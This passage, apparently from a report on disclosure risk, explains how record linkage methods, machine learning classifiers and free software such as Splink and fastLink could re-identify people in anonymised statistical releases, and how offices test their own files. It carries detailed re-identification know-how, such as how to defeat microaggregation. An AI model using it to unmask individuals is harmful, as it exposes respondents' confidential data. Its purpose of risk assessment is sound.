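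The basic model also treats each pair of records as independent of the others, so it can link record 3 to Tom Birch and to other people as well, even though the record can belong to only one person. *A Bayesian Approach to Linking Data Without Unique Identifiers* (2020) finds this weakness most serious when the shared variables do not separate true links from false ones well, as is usual in a release without names. Jaro addressed the problem by choosing the set of one-to-one links with the highest total weight.

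One-to-one linking can still go wrong, and one error then tends to cause another. Lin and Kolaczyk, in *Data Privacy for Record Linkage and Beyond*, give a toy example of two files that list the same four people. Two of them are women with similar names, and each has the wrong sex in one file. The linkage swaps their records. In the true data, one variable rises by 2 for each unit of the other, but in the linked data it falls by 1.6. An intruder who relied on this linkage would attribute each woman's confidential facts to the other.

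### Linking by distance

Figures such as turnover, wages or income seldom agree exactly across two files, so recording only whether they agree discards much of the evidence. Distance-based linkage measures how far apart two records are and links each record to the nearest one in the other file. The analyst first converts each variable to standard units, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that turnover in millions does not outweigh the number of staff. The usual measure is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

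Hundepool and colleagues write that distance-based linkage is simple and makes it easy to build in what the analyst knows about particular variables. They cite a 2001 comparison by Josep Domingo-Ferrer and Vicenç Torra in which it did better than probabilistic linkage. But the analyst has to choose a weight for each variable, and categorical variables such as occupation have no obvious distance between their values.

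Nearest-neighbour matching also gives no estimate of how likely a link is to be right. Every person has a nearest record, even someone who never took part in the survey. Torra and Stokes (2018), in *A formalization of re-identification in terms of compatible probabilities*, say that people should usually treat such links only as votes or as a guide to subjective probabilities. The Fellegi-Sunter model, by contrast, gives the probability of a match directly.

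Another flaw of Euclidean distance is that it ignores correlation. Suppose turnover and wage bill have a correlation of 0.9, and an intruder has two candidates for one released record. Firm A is one standard unit above the record on both variables. Firm B is 0.6 above on turnover and 0.6 below on wage bill. The distances are 1.41 for A and 0.85 for B, so the intruder picks B. But firms with higher turnover nearly always have higher wage bills, so it is unusual for a firm to be above the record on one and below it on the other.

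Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. For two variables in standard units with correlation r, and differences a and b, its square is:

(a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

This gives a distance of 1.03 for A and 2.68 for B, so the intruder picks A. With more variables, the calculation uses all their variances and correlations.

The difference matters for partly synthetic data, in which an office keeps some columns and replaces others with values from a statistical model. The model has to preserve correlations for the data to be useful, so if a firm's synthetic turnover comes out too high, its synthetic wage bill often will too. Mahalanobis distance gives little importance to such shared errors, while Euclidean distance counts them as two separate errors, which makes the true match look less likely. Torra, Abowd and Domingo-Ferrer (2006), in *Using Mahalanobis Distance-Based Record Linkage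 for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, found that Mahalanobis distance recovered far more of the true matches than Euclidean distance in some partly synthetic files. An office that had tested only with Euclidean distance would have badly underestimated the risk in those files.

Someone who knows how an office protected its data can link the files even better by designing a distance for that method. *Re-identification Methods for Masked Microdata* (Winkler, 2004) shows this for microaggregation. In microaggregation, the office sorts a variable, splits the values into groups of three or more and replaces each value with its group's average. If the office does this to one variable at a time, each published average narrows the match to only a few original records.

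In a file of 1,000 firms with groups of three, a turnover figure narrows the search to three firms. If wages are unrelated to turnover, adding the wage figure leaves more than one possible firm in only about 0.4 percent of cases. With groups of ten, three unrelated variables leave more than one firm in under 0.1 percent of cases. Winkler, a statistician at the US Census Bureau, concludes that an intruder who holds the original values can re-identify almost every record even with groups of ten. Groups of more than four can seriously distort regression results, so offices can't solve the problem by making the groups larger.

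### Testing a file against its own original

Statistical offices use the same methods to test their own releases. An office protects a file, tries to link each protected record back to the original file, and checks the links against the true matches, which it already knows. Hundepool and colleagues define the risk as the share of protected records that are linked correctly. The test is cheap and needs no outside data, and the office can repeat it for each version of the protection it is considering.

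The result depends heavily on the quality of the linkage. Winkler reports that offices have often tested files by looking for exact agreement, which misses records whose figures have changed only slightly. In another paper, *Re-identification Methods for Evaluating the Confidentiality of Analytically Valid Microdata*, Winkler argues that modern record linkage is likely to re-identify many more records than the methods usually used in confidentiality research. People who link administrative lists aim to identify more than 90 percent of the records, but Winkler considers a re-identification rate of 0.1 to 2 percent enough to show that a file is not ready for release.

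The main objection is that these tests give the tester data no real intruder would have. Shlomo and Skinner (2010), in *Assessing the Protection Provided by Misclassification-Based Disclosure Limitation Methods for Survey Microdata*, point out that linking to the original file assumes an intruder has outside data as good as the original. Such a test may also leave out the protection from sampling, since the tester knows that everyone in the original file is in the protected one.

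They use records from the 2001 UK census to show how much it helps an intruder to know that a target is in the sample. From about 1.47 million people, they drew a 1 percent sample of 14,683 records and used six linking variables: local authority, sex, age group, marital status, ethnicity and economic activity. They then swapped the local authorities of 10 percent of the records at random. An intruder who tried to match every record that was unique in the sample could expect about 322 correct matches, or 12 percent of the attempts. If the intruder knew that each target was in the sample, the estimate rose to 2,487 correct matches.

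The gap comes from dividing by f, the number of matching records in the file, instead of F, the number of matching people in the population. Shlomo and Skinner's approximate formula also accounts for swapping. It multiplies 1/F by the chance that a record's values are unaltered, where F now counts the people who would show the same values after swapping. If 10 percent of records have a false district, the chance that a match to Tom Birch is correct falls from 25 percent to 22.5 percent. For an intruder who knows he took part, it falls from 100 percent to about 90 percent.

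In a simulation with 11 to 30 yes-or-no linking variables, Shlomo and Skinner also found that the risk rose rapidly with each added variable when the data had no errors. When the data had errors, the risk peaked and then fell, because a record with many variables is likely to have at least one that is wrong. But this fall assumes that the intruder accepts only exact agreement on every variable. A Fellegi-Sunter score can tolerate a few disagreements, and Winkler argues that accurate variables can make up for a moderate number of badly distorted ones, so errors are not a reliable way to protect a file with many columns.

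A real intruder sometimes holds the original values. In 1995 the US Census Bureau was preparing a survey file with added income figures from tax returns, and the tax authority had those figures with names attached. Winkler recounts that he and his colleague Jay Kim protected the file with random noise, found that a small proportion of records might still be re-identified, and swapped some values before the release.

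For most other releases, a test against the original file is best treated as a worst case. If a strong linkage method finds almost nothing even with the original, an intruder who uses the same method with poorer data should do no better. If it finds many matches, the office still doesn't know how many a realistic intruder would find, and needs a second test with outside data that an intruder could obtain. In 2025 Breithaupt and Gottschalk, of the German research institute ZEW, ran such a test on a file from a survey of innovation in German firms. They tried to match the file to a database of firms, then added information from the firms' websites. The re-identification risk was small, and the web data increased it only slightly.

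## Linking with machine learning

Fellegi and Sunter's model sorts pairs of records into matches and non-matches. Machine learning researchers call this kind of task classification, and they have built many general-purpose programs, called classifiers, that learn to do it from examples. For each candidate pair, a classifier takes the comparison vector as input and predicts whether the two records belong to the same person.

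A classifier makes choices that an expert once made by hand, such as how much weight to give each field. The EM algorithm can estimate these weights too, but a classifier can also learn which combinations of fields matter. For example, a classifier whose training examples include enough people who moved learns not to count a changed district and a changed occupation as two separate signs of a non-match.

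The welder in the shipyard district is a harder case because the comparison vector records that the occupations agree but not what they are. *FlexRL* (2026), which describes a linkage software package, points out that comparison vectors discard some of the information in the records. An analyst can restore some of it by adding a column for how common the occupation is in that district. The classifier can then learn when agreement on occupation is weak evidence of a match.

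A program can also learn which similarity measure to use. Two versions of a job title may look close by one measure and far apart by another, and Ritchie and Smith warn that this choice can dramatically change how hard it is to separate matches from non-matches. Choosing one of five measures for each of four text fields gives 625 combinations, which a program can compare much more easily than a person working by hand.

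### Classifiers trained on known matches

Supervised classifiers learn from pairs of records already labelled "match" or "non-match". The easiest classifier to follow is the decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about a pair. The program tries many possible questions, such as whether the birth years are within one year of each other, and keeps the one that best separates the labelled matches from the non-matches. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups this question creates. Occupation can therefore count for a lot when the districts agree and for little when they differ, without anyone writing a rule for it.

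A single decision tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training pairs. A random forest reduces this problem by growing hundreds of trees, each from a random selection of pairs and fields, and taking a majority vote. Gradient boosting grows trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the previous ones. Both methods work well on files that mix numbers with categories.

A support vector machine treats each comparison vector as a point in space and separates matches from non-matches with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. It works well with graded similarity scores but becomes slow to train on large files. Neural networks combine the fields in successive layers and can learn complicated patterns, but they usually need many more labelled pairs.

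In 2025, health researchers tried several of these methods on a cancer registry and insurance claims, which had only a few variables in common. *Exploring the Complexity of Real‐World Health Data Record Linkage* reports these results:

| Method | Claimed matches | Correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 280 | 161 | 58% | 79% |
| Logistic regression (one weight per field) | 246 | 155 | 63% | 76% |
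| Random forest | 249 | 147 | 59% | 72% |
| Gradient boosting | 213 | 164 | 77% | 81% |
| Neural network | 286 | 94 | 33% | 46% |

With only about 200 true matches to find, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Gradient boosting was the only method that clearly beat the rules, mainly because it made fewer than half as many false claims. The neural network did far worse than the rules. Probabilistic linkage failed altogether because, with so few variables, the match weights hardly varied.

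*The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), a simulation of Germany's planned register-based census, reports the opposite, that the Fellegi-Sunter model still generally does best in comparisons. But it links files that contain names, full dates of birth and places of birth. These fields distinguish people so well that a simple sum of weights already separates most matching pairs from non-matching ones, leaving a classifier little to improve. Released microdata have no names, so the cancer registry is the closer comparison.

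Classifiers need a threshold too. Tokle and Bender, in *Record Linkage*, explain that the scores mean little by themselves and a threshold that suits one job may not suit another. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* shows the trade-off between finding more matches and making fewer errors for a commercial tool that uses gradient boosting. Two Los Angeles hospital systems used it to look for shared patients in a group of 849,157. The strictest threshold matched 9 percent of the group with an estimated precision of 100 percent, and the loosest matched 29 percent with an estimated precision of 98.7 percent. The precision estimates come from two reviewers' check of a sample of 1,200 patients, which an intruder usually can't do.

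### Learned distances

A program can also learn the weights for distance-based linkage. Abril, Navarro-Arribas and Torra (2012), in *Improving record linkage with supervised learning for disclosure risk assessment*, learned them from a file and its protected copy. In their method, the squared distance between two records is a weighted average of the squared differences on each variable. Every protected record should be closer to its own original than to any other, and the program finds the weights that make this fail for as few records as possible.

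Suppose an office altered income slightly and savings heavily. A person's protected record differs from the original by 0.1 standard units on income and 1.5 on savings. A stranger's record differs by 0.6 on both. With equal weights, the squared distances are 1.13 for the right record and 0.36 for the stranger's, so the intruder picks the stranger's record. With a weight of 0.95 on income and 0.05 on savings, the distances are 0.12 and 0.36, and the intruder picks the right record.

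Abril and his co-authors tested this on 1,080 records from a US Census Bureau survey, using seven numerical variables. When every variable had the same degree of protection, learning the weights helped little. Under rank swapping, which exchanges each value with another of similar rank, the share of records linked correctly rose from 95.1 to 97.0 percent on average. They concluded that for evenly protected files, an office can reasonably use equal weights and allow for an error of about five points. Searching for the best weights also took more than a week for some files.

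Learned weights linked far more records than equal weights when a file's variables were unevenly protected. In one such file, microaggregation had grouped records in twos for five variables and in eights for the other two. Equal weights linked 42 percent of the records correctly, and learned weights linked 90 percent. On 500 records not used in training, the figures were 39 and 87 percent. A statistical office that tested this file only with equal weights would have missed more than half of the correct links that learned weights found.

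Much of that risk came from the survey weight, a number the Census Bureau calculates to show how many people each respondent represents. The program put 85 percent of its weighting on this variable, which no outsider would have, so the result is a worst case. However, an intruder may not need known matches to find the lightly protected columns, because counting how often each value repeats in a microaggregated column reveals the size of its groups.

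Abril, Torra and Navarro-Arribas later replaced the weighted average with a more flexible function that can account for interactions between variables. This function did about as well as, or better than, the other learned distances they compared it with.

### Who has known matches

A statistical office can train a classifier on its own true matches, but an intruder rarely has any. Labelled pairs are scarce in ordinary linkage too, and *Maximum entropy classification for record linkage*, published in Statistics Canada's journal, describes linkage without them as by far the most common case in practice. Non-matches are easy to collect, because two records picked at random almost always belong to different people.

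This difference is often hard to see in published tests. *Linking Electronic Health Records for Multiple Sclerosis Research* trained its classifiers on 75 percent of all possible record pairs, labeled with the correct answers, and tested them on the other 25 percent. This design is useful to an office that wants to know the worst case, but much less useful for judging what an intruder who starts with no answers could do.

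Reviewers can label pairs by hand instead if the records contain enough identifying detail. *The use of Supervised Learning to perform pairwise classification for Record Linkage* (Pereira, Meira Junior and Guerra Junior, 2024) describes more than 28,000 manually reviewed pairs from Brazil's public health system, whose records had names, dates of birth and postcodes. A reviewer who can compare only age group and district cannot tell whether a named person matches a nameless record.

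Active learning reduces the number of labels needed. The program trains a classifier on a few labelled pairs, and a person then labels the pairs with the least certain predictions. In another version, the program trains several classifiers and the person labels the pairs on which the classifiers disagree. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes active learning as a way to extend a small set of labels to much larger files. Labelling costs an office almost nothing, because the office can look up the answers. An intruder would have to investigate the most doubtful pairs in the file. If each check costs £20, as in the earlier example, 200 labels would cost £4,000.

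Sometimes part of a file contains better identifiers than the rest. Tokle and Bender give the example of a list in which only a tenth of the records have a date of birth. Name and date of birth link that tenth almost without error, and those links can train a classifier for the other nine tenths. This works only if the tenth is representative. In a release, the easiest records to identify belong to people with unusual characteristics, so they are poor training examples for everyone else.

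An intruder who knows some of the participants, or who has a leaked part of the original file, has real matches to train a model on. *Assessing Linkage Risk in Pseudonymized Datasets Under Modern Machine Learning Algorithms* (Acosta Der Megerdichian, 2026), a student thesis, includes a test in which part of the original data has leaked. Across all its tests, even fairly simple models could link the files well, and stronger cryptography did not consistently prevent this. Encrypting an identifier leaves the patterns in the other columns intact. The 2012 result on 500 new records also suggests that matches from one part of a file help to link the rest, although its training set had 400 known matches, which few intruders could collect.

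Intruders can also create artificial matches by applying the protection methods the office describes to a copy of their own file, then training a classifier to link the two versions. The classifier would learn the effects of swapping or noise, but not how often the intruder's data are wrong or out of date. An office could use the same method to estimate how well an intruder without real matches might link records.

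### Clustering, self-training and ensembles

Clustering programs such as k-means work without labels. They divide the comparison vectors into groups of similar ones, and the analyst treats the group closest to full agreement as the matches. This fails when most of the variation among pairs has little to do with whether they match. In the earlier example of 1,000 names and 10,000 records, half of the ten million pairs agree on sex, but only about 1 percent agree on birth year and 1 percent on district. With two groups, k-means would separate the pairs by whether they agree on sex. The "match" group would contain about five million pairs, of which only 980 would be true matches. Clustering works better after strict blocking, when true matches make up a large share of the remaining pairs.

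Self-training begins with the pairs that are easiest to classify. Jurek, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *A Novel Ensemble Learning Approach to Unsupervised Record Linkage*, use pairs that agree on almost everything as example matches and pairs that differ on almost everything as example non-matches. A support vector machine trained on these examples, called seeds, classifies the other pairs. The program adds the pairs with the most confident predictions to the training set and repeats these steps until every pair has a label.

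Jurek and colleagues found that the method's final accuracy was most closely related to the precision of the match seeds and to the share of all non-matches that the seeds covered. In the earlier example, 673 pairs agreed on sex, birth year, district and occupation, and 670 of them were true matches, so they would make excellent seeds. Without occupation, about 1,460 pairs agree on the other three fields, and only 57 percent of them are true matches. A classifier trained on those seeds would treat many pairs of different people as matches. Self-training therefore works well on releases with many detailed columns and badly on those with a few coarse ones.

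An ensemble takes the majority vote of several classifiers. It improves on its members only if they make different errors. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong about 10 percent of the pairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about only 2.8 percent, but if all three are wrong about the same pairs, it is still wrong about 10 percent.

Without labels, nobody can tell in advance which similarity measures will work best. Jurek and colleagues avoided having to choose by building an ensemble and giving each member a different combination of measures. They kept the ten members whose seeds overlapped least, then dropped those that agreed with the majority less often than average. In one test, two of the ten agreed with the majority on only 30 percent of the disputed pairs. The ensemble did about as well as its best single member on all four of their datasets.

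### What the F scores show

Simple accuracy is a useless measure for linkage, because nearly all pairs are non-matches. One of the four datasets, a list of restaurants, has 112 matches among 372,816 pairs, so a program that rejected every pair would be right 99.97 percent of the time. Researchers therefore report the F score:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. A precision of 10 percent and a recall of 100 percent give an F score of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55. The other three datasets that Jurek and colleagues used are lists of computer science publications.

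| Dataset | Possible pairs | Ensemble precision | Ensemble recall | Ensemble F | Best supervised F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 372,816 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Cora | 837,865 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| DBLP-ACM | 6.0 million | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 168 million | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

On the first three datasets, having no known matches lowered scores by only two to four points. The true gap may be smaller, because the supervised scores are the best of ten attempts with different similarity measures, chosen by checking them against the correct matches. After blocking, the ensemble took less than an hour and a half to process the largest dataset on a desktop computer. Ritchie and Smith took these results as a sign that the attainable quality of matching is "rather high".

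That conclusion holds for restaurants and publications, which have nearly unique names and titles. Released microdata have no comparable fields. The fourth dataset may be a better guide because it has many missing values, which the researchers suspect caused the low scores. The ensemble gives more weight to the fields that best separate its seeds. This weighting helped on the other datasets, but on the fourth it cut the precision of the match seeds from 100 percent to 50 percent or less. Offices often blank out risky values, so an intruder could have the same problem with a release.

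An intruder can't calculate an F score without knowing the true matches. Researchers have proposed a substitute, the pseudo F-measure, which assumes that each record in one file matches at most one record in the other. Jurek and colleagues cite a study in which the pseudo F-measure was often negatively correlated with the true F score on real data, so an intruder who used it to choose a linkage method could end up with one of the worst.

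F scores can also mislead even when the true matches are known. *Incremental Clustering Techniques for Multi-Party Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage* (2019) cites research that found problems with using them to compare classifiers at different thresholds. Measures with similar names can differ too. The cancer registry comparison reports an F* of 65 percent for gradient boosting, while the ordinary F score for the same result is 79 percent. F* is the number of correct matches divided by the number of pairs that are claimed matches, true matches or both.

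### When true matches are rare

A classifier's precision depends on the share of pairs that are true matches. If an intruder compares 10,000 named people with 10,000 records and everyone is in both files, there are 100 million pairs, of which 10,000 are matches. A classifier with a recall of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent finds 9,500 of the matches but also accepts about 100,000 of the 99.99 million non-matches, so its precision is about 9 percent. The table shows the same classifier with different numbers of non-matches.

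| Matches among the pairs | Non-matches | Correct claims | False claims | Precision | F score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 100 | 990,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 90.6% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 9,500 | 99,990 | 8.7% | 0.16 |

Recent benchmarks often have a far higher share of matches than a real linkage would. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) uses 2,194 pairs of products, half of which are matches. The two catalogues they come from have 1,081 and 1,092 products, so only about one in 1,100 of all possible pairs is a match. The non-matches are random pairs, which are usually easy to reject. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), 76.9 percent of the 755,540 pairs are matches. A program that called every pair a match would get an F score of 0.87.

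Rare matches also make training harder, because a classifier that sees one match for every 10,000 non-matches can be right almost every time by rejecting every pair. Analysts therefore often repeat the matches or discard some non-matches, as in *An oversampling-undersampling strategy for large-scale data linkage*. The resulting probabilities apply only to the artificial mix. If a classifier trained on equal numbers gives a pair a 99 percent chance of being a match, the odds are 99 to 1. In a real file with 10,000 non-matches for every match, the odds fall to about 1 in 100, so the true probability is about 1 percent. An intruder who doesn't make this correction will greatly overestimate the chance that a match is right.

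Blocking removes many non-matches, but the classifier would have rejected most of them anyway. The pairs that the classifier wrongly accepts usually agree on most fields, often including the one used for blocking. Searching for near neighbours is a newer way to reduce the number of pairs to compare. Tuoto and Tosco (2026), in *Rethinking data linkage through machine learning techniques*, combine a fast approximate search for similar records with an optimisation step that selects the final links. They report that this method is much faster than other fast linkage packages and effective at avoiding false links.

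Allowing only one claim per person can help much more. In the example, each person has about ten false candidates on average. If the true record always has the highest score when the classifier accepts it, 9,500 of the 10,000 claims are correct. If the true and false candidates all have the same score, the intruder has to pick at random and gets about 950 right. The false-positive rate is the same in both cases, so an office can find out which applies to its file only by running the linkage on the full set of pairs and counting the correct claims.

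### Where learning helps and where it cannot

Machine learning helps most when the fields contain errors, because a classifier can learn which disagreements are common among true matches, but machine learning can't fully make up for bad data. In simulations of administrative records, Prindle, Suthar and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Record Linkage for Families (PRLF)*, found that accuracy depended largely on missing and wrong values, and much less on the share of people in both files.

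Linking can also succeed by combining many variables that each reveal only a little. In another of the 2012 tests, Abril and his co-authors added a different amount of noise to each variable. The most revealing variable identified 29.5 percent of the records on its own and the least revealing 4 percent, but all seven together identified every record.

Weak variables are often related, which causes trouble for methods that assume independence. In *CVPL*, Khvatov and Neyman (2026) simulated 10,000 marketing records and protected them in 19 ways. Fellegi-Sunter linkage produced matches for 93 percent of the records, but only 13 percent of the matches were correct. Using their own method, which compares whole patterns of behaviour, they attributed 60.4 percent of the risk to columns outside the usual linking variables, even in files that met k-anonymity. But this method counts a record as linkable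 if any sufficiently similar record exists, even if it is the wrong one, and it assumes the intruder has the original file. It is therefore useful for finding columns that an assessment has overlooked, but the 60.4 percent doesn't measure how many people an intruder could identify.

Machine learning also helps an intruder who doesn't know how the office altered the data, as the unevenly protected files showed. An office that protects some columns more than others should therefore include a machine learning method in its tests.

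Machine learning doesn't help re-identify people when many of them share the same few coarse categories. Any classifier gives identical scores to two records with identical values on every linking variable, so more training wouldn't help determine which of the two 34-year-old women from Eastbrook is Ruth Alder.

An office can calculate this limit without running any linkage. Suppose a release has 10,000 records, and the only linking variables are sex, ten age bands and ten districts, which divide the records into 200 groups. An intruder has exact details for all 10,000 people and makes one claim for each. In a group of 50 people, each claim has a 1 in 50 chance of being right, so the intruder can expect one correct claim per group. That gives 200 expected correct claims, or 2 percent of the total, whatever the linkage method. Attribute disclosure would still be possible.

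When two records have the same age and sex, only extra information can tell them apart. Kroll (2014), in *A graph theoretic linkage attack on microdata in a metric space*, studied files that also give the distances between respondents' homes, which researchers want for spatial analysis. Only one of the two records may be the right distance from several other people in the intruder's file. In simulations, matching on these distances identified some people whom ordinary linkage could not. Adding a little random noise to the locations left a real risk of re-identification, and adding enough to remove that risk made the data nearly useless for further analysis.

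## Free software for record linkage

An intruder doesn't have to program these methods, because free packages already include them. A newcomer is likely to find Splink, dedupe and the Python Record Linkage Toolkit, which run in Python, and fastLink, RecordLinkage and reclin2, which run in R. People mostly use these packages to clean up files of names and addresses, so their speed tests cover easier jobs than linking a list of names to a release that has none.

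### The six packages

The UK's Ministry of Justice built Splink to link records from its courts, prisons and probation systems, which had no common number for each person. Analysts used to wait up to a year for linked data, according to the ministry's *Splink Master Record*, a public description of the tool. The ministry first tried the free packages available, but none could handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. Splink uses the Fellegi-Sunter model and estimates its weights with the EM algorithm. The user has to write the blocking rules and decide how to compare each field.

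The Ministry of Justice's *Splink* reports that by July 2021 the ministry had linked up to about 15 million records in under an hour, using software that can spread the work over several computers. The ministry's current documentation, *Fast, accurate and scalable probabilistic data linkage*, says that linking a million records takes about one minute on a laptop, and suggests larger cloud systems for more than 100 million. A million records form about 500 billion pairs, far more than a laptop can compare in a minute, so this speed must depend on blocking rules that discard nearly all the pairs.

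Splink's mathematical model comes from fastLink, which three political scientists wrote for colleagues who merge surveys with large administrative files. In their 2019 paper, *Using a Probabilistic Model to Assist Merging of Large-scale Administrative Records*, Enamorado, Fifield and Imai timed fastLink against two other programs that run the same model. They used a laptop with 8 GB of memory and pairs of equally large files from California voter records, containing names, street addresses and years of birth.

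| Package | Records in each file | Possible pairs | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastLink | 150,000 | 22.5 billion | under 6 hours |
| RecordLinkage | 40,000 | 1.6 billion | over 6 hours |
| Python Record Linkage Toolkit | 20,000 | 400 million | over 24 hours |

With eight cores, fastLink needed less than three hours. Its developers measured these times several years ago, so current versions of the other two packages may be faster. For their largest job, Enamorado and his co-authors used a cluster of 16 machines to link two nationwide US voter files of more than 160 million records each. Even at the strictest threshold, fastLink matched 93 percent of voters, compared with 66 percent for exact matching.

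Forest Gregg and Derek Eder of the company DataMade wrote Dedupe for journalists, academics and businesses whose files, such as lists of campaign donations, record the same person in several ways. The user marks pairs of records as the same person or not, and the program learns the weights and the blocking rules from these answers. It runs on a laptop. One of the developers' examples of "very large data" has about 700,000 Illinois campaign donors. *Remove duplicates from millions of records with Python Dedupe Library* (2022) describes a programmer who had to process 16 million records in batches on a rented server with a lot of memory. An intruder would have little use for Dedupe, because people can't label pairs reliably when one record has no name.

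The Python Record Linkage Toolkit provides parts for blocking, comparing and classifying records, which the user has to assemble. Jonathan de Bruin of Utrecht University wrote it for research and for small or medium-sized files. RecordLinkage, by Murat Sariyar and Andreas Borg, lets users run and compare several methods, including match weights and machine learning classifiers. Jan van der Laan of Statistics Netherlands designed reclin2 so that users could replace any step with their own. In the benchmark in van der Laan's *reclin2* (2022), fastLink did best and reclin2 was not far behind. The September 2025 version of reclin2 includes guides to linking with machine learning and to spreading a job over several machines.

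### What the software saves

The packages remove most of the programming and the need to set weights by hand. Computing time hardly matters for small jobs. Even the slowest package in the table, whose top speed was about 17 million pairs an hour, would compare the 10 million pairs in the earlier example in a little over half an hour without blocking.

Speed matters more to an intruder who holds a file on a whole population. Comparing a register of 50 million people with a release of 500,000 records involves 25 trillion pairs. At fastLink's speed on one core, about 3.75 billion pairs an hour, that would take nine months. If both files place each person in one of 300 equally large districts, comparing only records from the same district (blocking) cuts the time to about 22 hours.

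The Ministry of Justice uses Splink to link about 66 million records from six of its systems. Staff now refresh the links every week, whereas analysts used to wait up to a year. Splink alone saves less time than this comparison suggests, because the old delay covered much more than computing: different teams linked records in different ways, partly by hand.

Free software can also replace a paid service. Two researchers had asked the polling company YouGov to find its survey respondents in a database of five million campaign donors. YouGov's secret method matched 4,534 people, and fastLink matched 4,797. Enamorado and his co-authors then compared the amounts respondents said they had given with the donor records. The correlation was 0.57 among people matched only by fastLink and 0.42 among those matched only by YouGov's method. fastLink also estimated that fewer than 1 percent of its matches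 were false and that it had missed 17 percent of the true ones. YouGov's method did not provide these estimates.

### What it leaves to the user

None of the packages supplies a file of names, and all of them work best on well-prepared data. The Ministry of Justice (2026) says running Splink once is "usually straightforward", but its staff still clean each source separately, looking for placeholder dates of birth and "unknown" postcodes that would make strangers appear to match. Much of the ready-made help in these packages is for names and addresses. An intruder would still have to work out which occupation code covers "shop manager", or how the districts in an old customer list correspond to those in the release.

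This kind of expertise can take years to build. Ritchie and Smith give the example of the ONS's business register, for which staff developed a long set of preparation rules to link company and tax records. They were not sure that the experience would carry over to other data. Even names and addresses often have more gaps and errors than people expect. In *Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage in the context of a National Statistics Institute*, Schnell reports files in which more than 20 percent of records have incomplete or wrong identifiers.

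Users must also choose the blocking rules, and a careless rule can require a lot of computation. The ministry's staff watch for sudden jumps in the number of candidate pairs, which happen when an important field becomes less complete and the program falls back on looser rules.

Two known weaknesses of these packages affect re-identification. Splink's documentation advises users to supply columns that are not highly correlated, but a typical release seldom has such columns. In 270 simulated settings, fastLink often made many errors when the two files had few people in common. An intruder who compares a customer list with a 1 percent sample faces this problem. Enamorado and his co-authors recommend careful blocking in such cases, and for the donor study they divided the files into 102 blocks by state and sex.

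Judging errors is even harder. The Ministry of Justice has people label sample pairs by hand, but it does not treat the labels as the truth, because people disagree about the same pairs. Its staff can at least see names and addresses, which a release leaves out. Schnell says people who have never worked on a large linkage, such as a census, widely underestimate how much of this manual work it needs.

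### Tools for data holders

Other free packages help offices measure the risk in their own files. One is sdcMicro, an R package by Matthias Templ and colleagues in Austria. The user chooses the linking variables, and the program counts how many records share each combination of values and uses the survey weights to estimate how many people in the population share it. It then calculates the risk for each record and the expected number of re-identifications in the file, like the 1.35 in the five-row example. The user can then apply protections such as suppression, microaggregation or noise and see how far the risk falls.

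ARX, a program developed at the Technical University of Munich, calculates risk for three kinds of intruder. The "prosecutor" knows that the target is in the file, the "journalist" does not, and the "marketer" wants to identify as many people as possible. Like sdcMicro, ARX calculates risk mainly from group sizes and doesn't try to link the file to a real list of names. An office still needs one of the linkage packages to learn how well an intruder with imperfect data would do.

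Anonymeter, from the German company Statice, tests synthetic data by simulating attacks. It measures whether the synthetic file helps an intruder single out one person, connect two sets of facts about the same person, or infer a fact the intruder lacks. It repeats the attacks on people whose records were not used to make the synthetic file. If the attacks succeed equally often on both groups, the intruder is learning about the population in general, not about anyone's own record.

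Programs for making synthetic data are also freely available, including the R package synthpop, which Hu and Bowen (2023) mention in their review of the field, *Advancing Microdata Privacy Protection*.

### Would withholding the software help?

Public bodies write and use much of this software. The ONS used Splink for the 2021 census and for its business register, and Lewisham Council in London used it to find and enrol more than 500 additional families entitled to free school meals. Schnell notes that statistical offices link records at many stages of their work, for example to remove duplicates from the lists they sample from. Publishing Splink's code has also improved it, because the ONS reviewed the code without help from the ministry and found an important bug.

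Withholding the packages now would hurt these users and do little to stop an intruder. People had downloaded Splink 2 million times by 2022 (Linacre, Lindsay and colleagues, 2022), and the model it runs has been public since 1969. General machine learning libraries would also remain available. Ritchie and Smith list free implementations of the standard classifiers in Java, Python and R.

A 2018 warning that anyone could have strong methods came with the caveat that an intruder would still need the skill to frame the problem. That caveat was still fair after free packages became fast, at least while the intruder had to write the code that connected the pieces.

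### Coding assistants

Coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run code, have since taken over much of that work. In *My personal tipping point* (2026), a developer describes writing most of a week's code with them in January 2026. The developer stresses that they make it feasible to do "fiddly, one-off tasks" that were not worth the time before, and linking one list to one release is such a task. Willison (2026) quotes the engineer Charity Majors, who said that producing code had become "effectively free and instant" during 2025.

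The same people disagree about how much skill this replaces. Majors argues that AI calls for more engineering discipline. Rackauckas (2026), in *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, reports that his agents propose tens to hundreds of changes a day to scientific software and that many succeed, while students with the same tools send in obvious "bot spam". He attributes the difference to knowledge of the code and the subject. Marginally Interesting (2026), a machine learning blog, similarly argues that people with no training can get a working text classifier from a single instruction but still have to find out whether its answers are right. All of this is personal experience, and none of it concerns record linkage.

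Coding agents reduce the cost of attacks most when the intruder is looking for a small group, because programming costs much the same however many people the intruder is looking for. Suppose, using the cost formula from the scenarios with invented figures, that an intruder already has a list of names and pays £4,000 for programming and £1 for each claim, of which 40 percent are correct. If a coding agent cuts the programming cost to £400, the cost per correct match falls from £12.50 to £3.50 for 1,000 claims, and from about £500 to about £50 for 20 claims.

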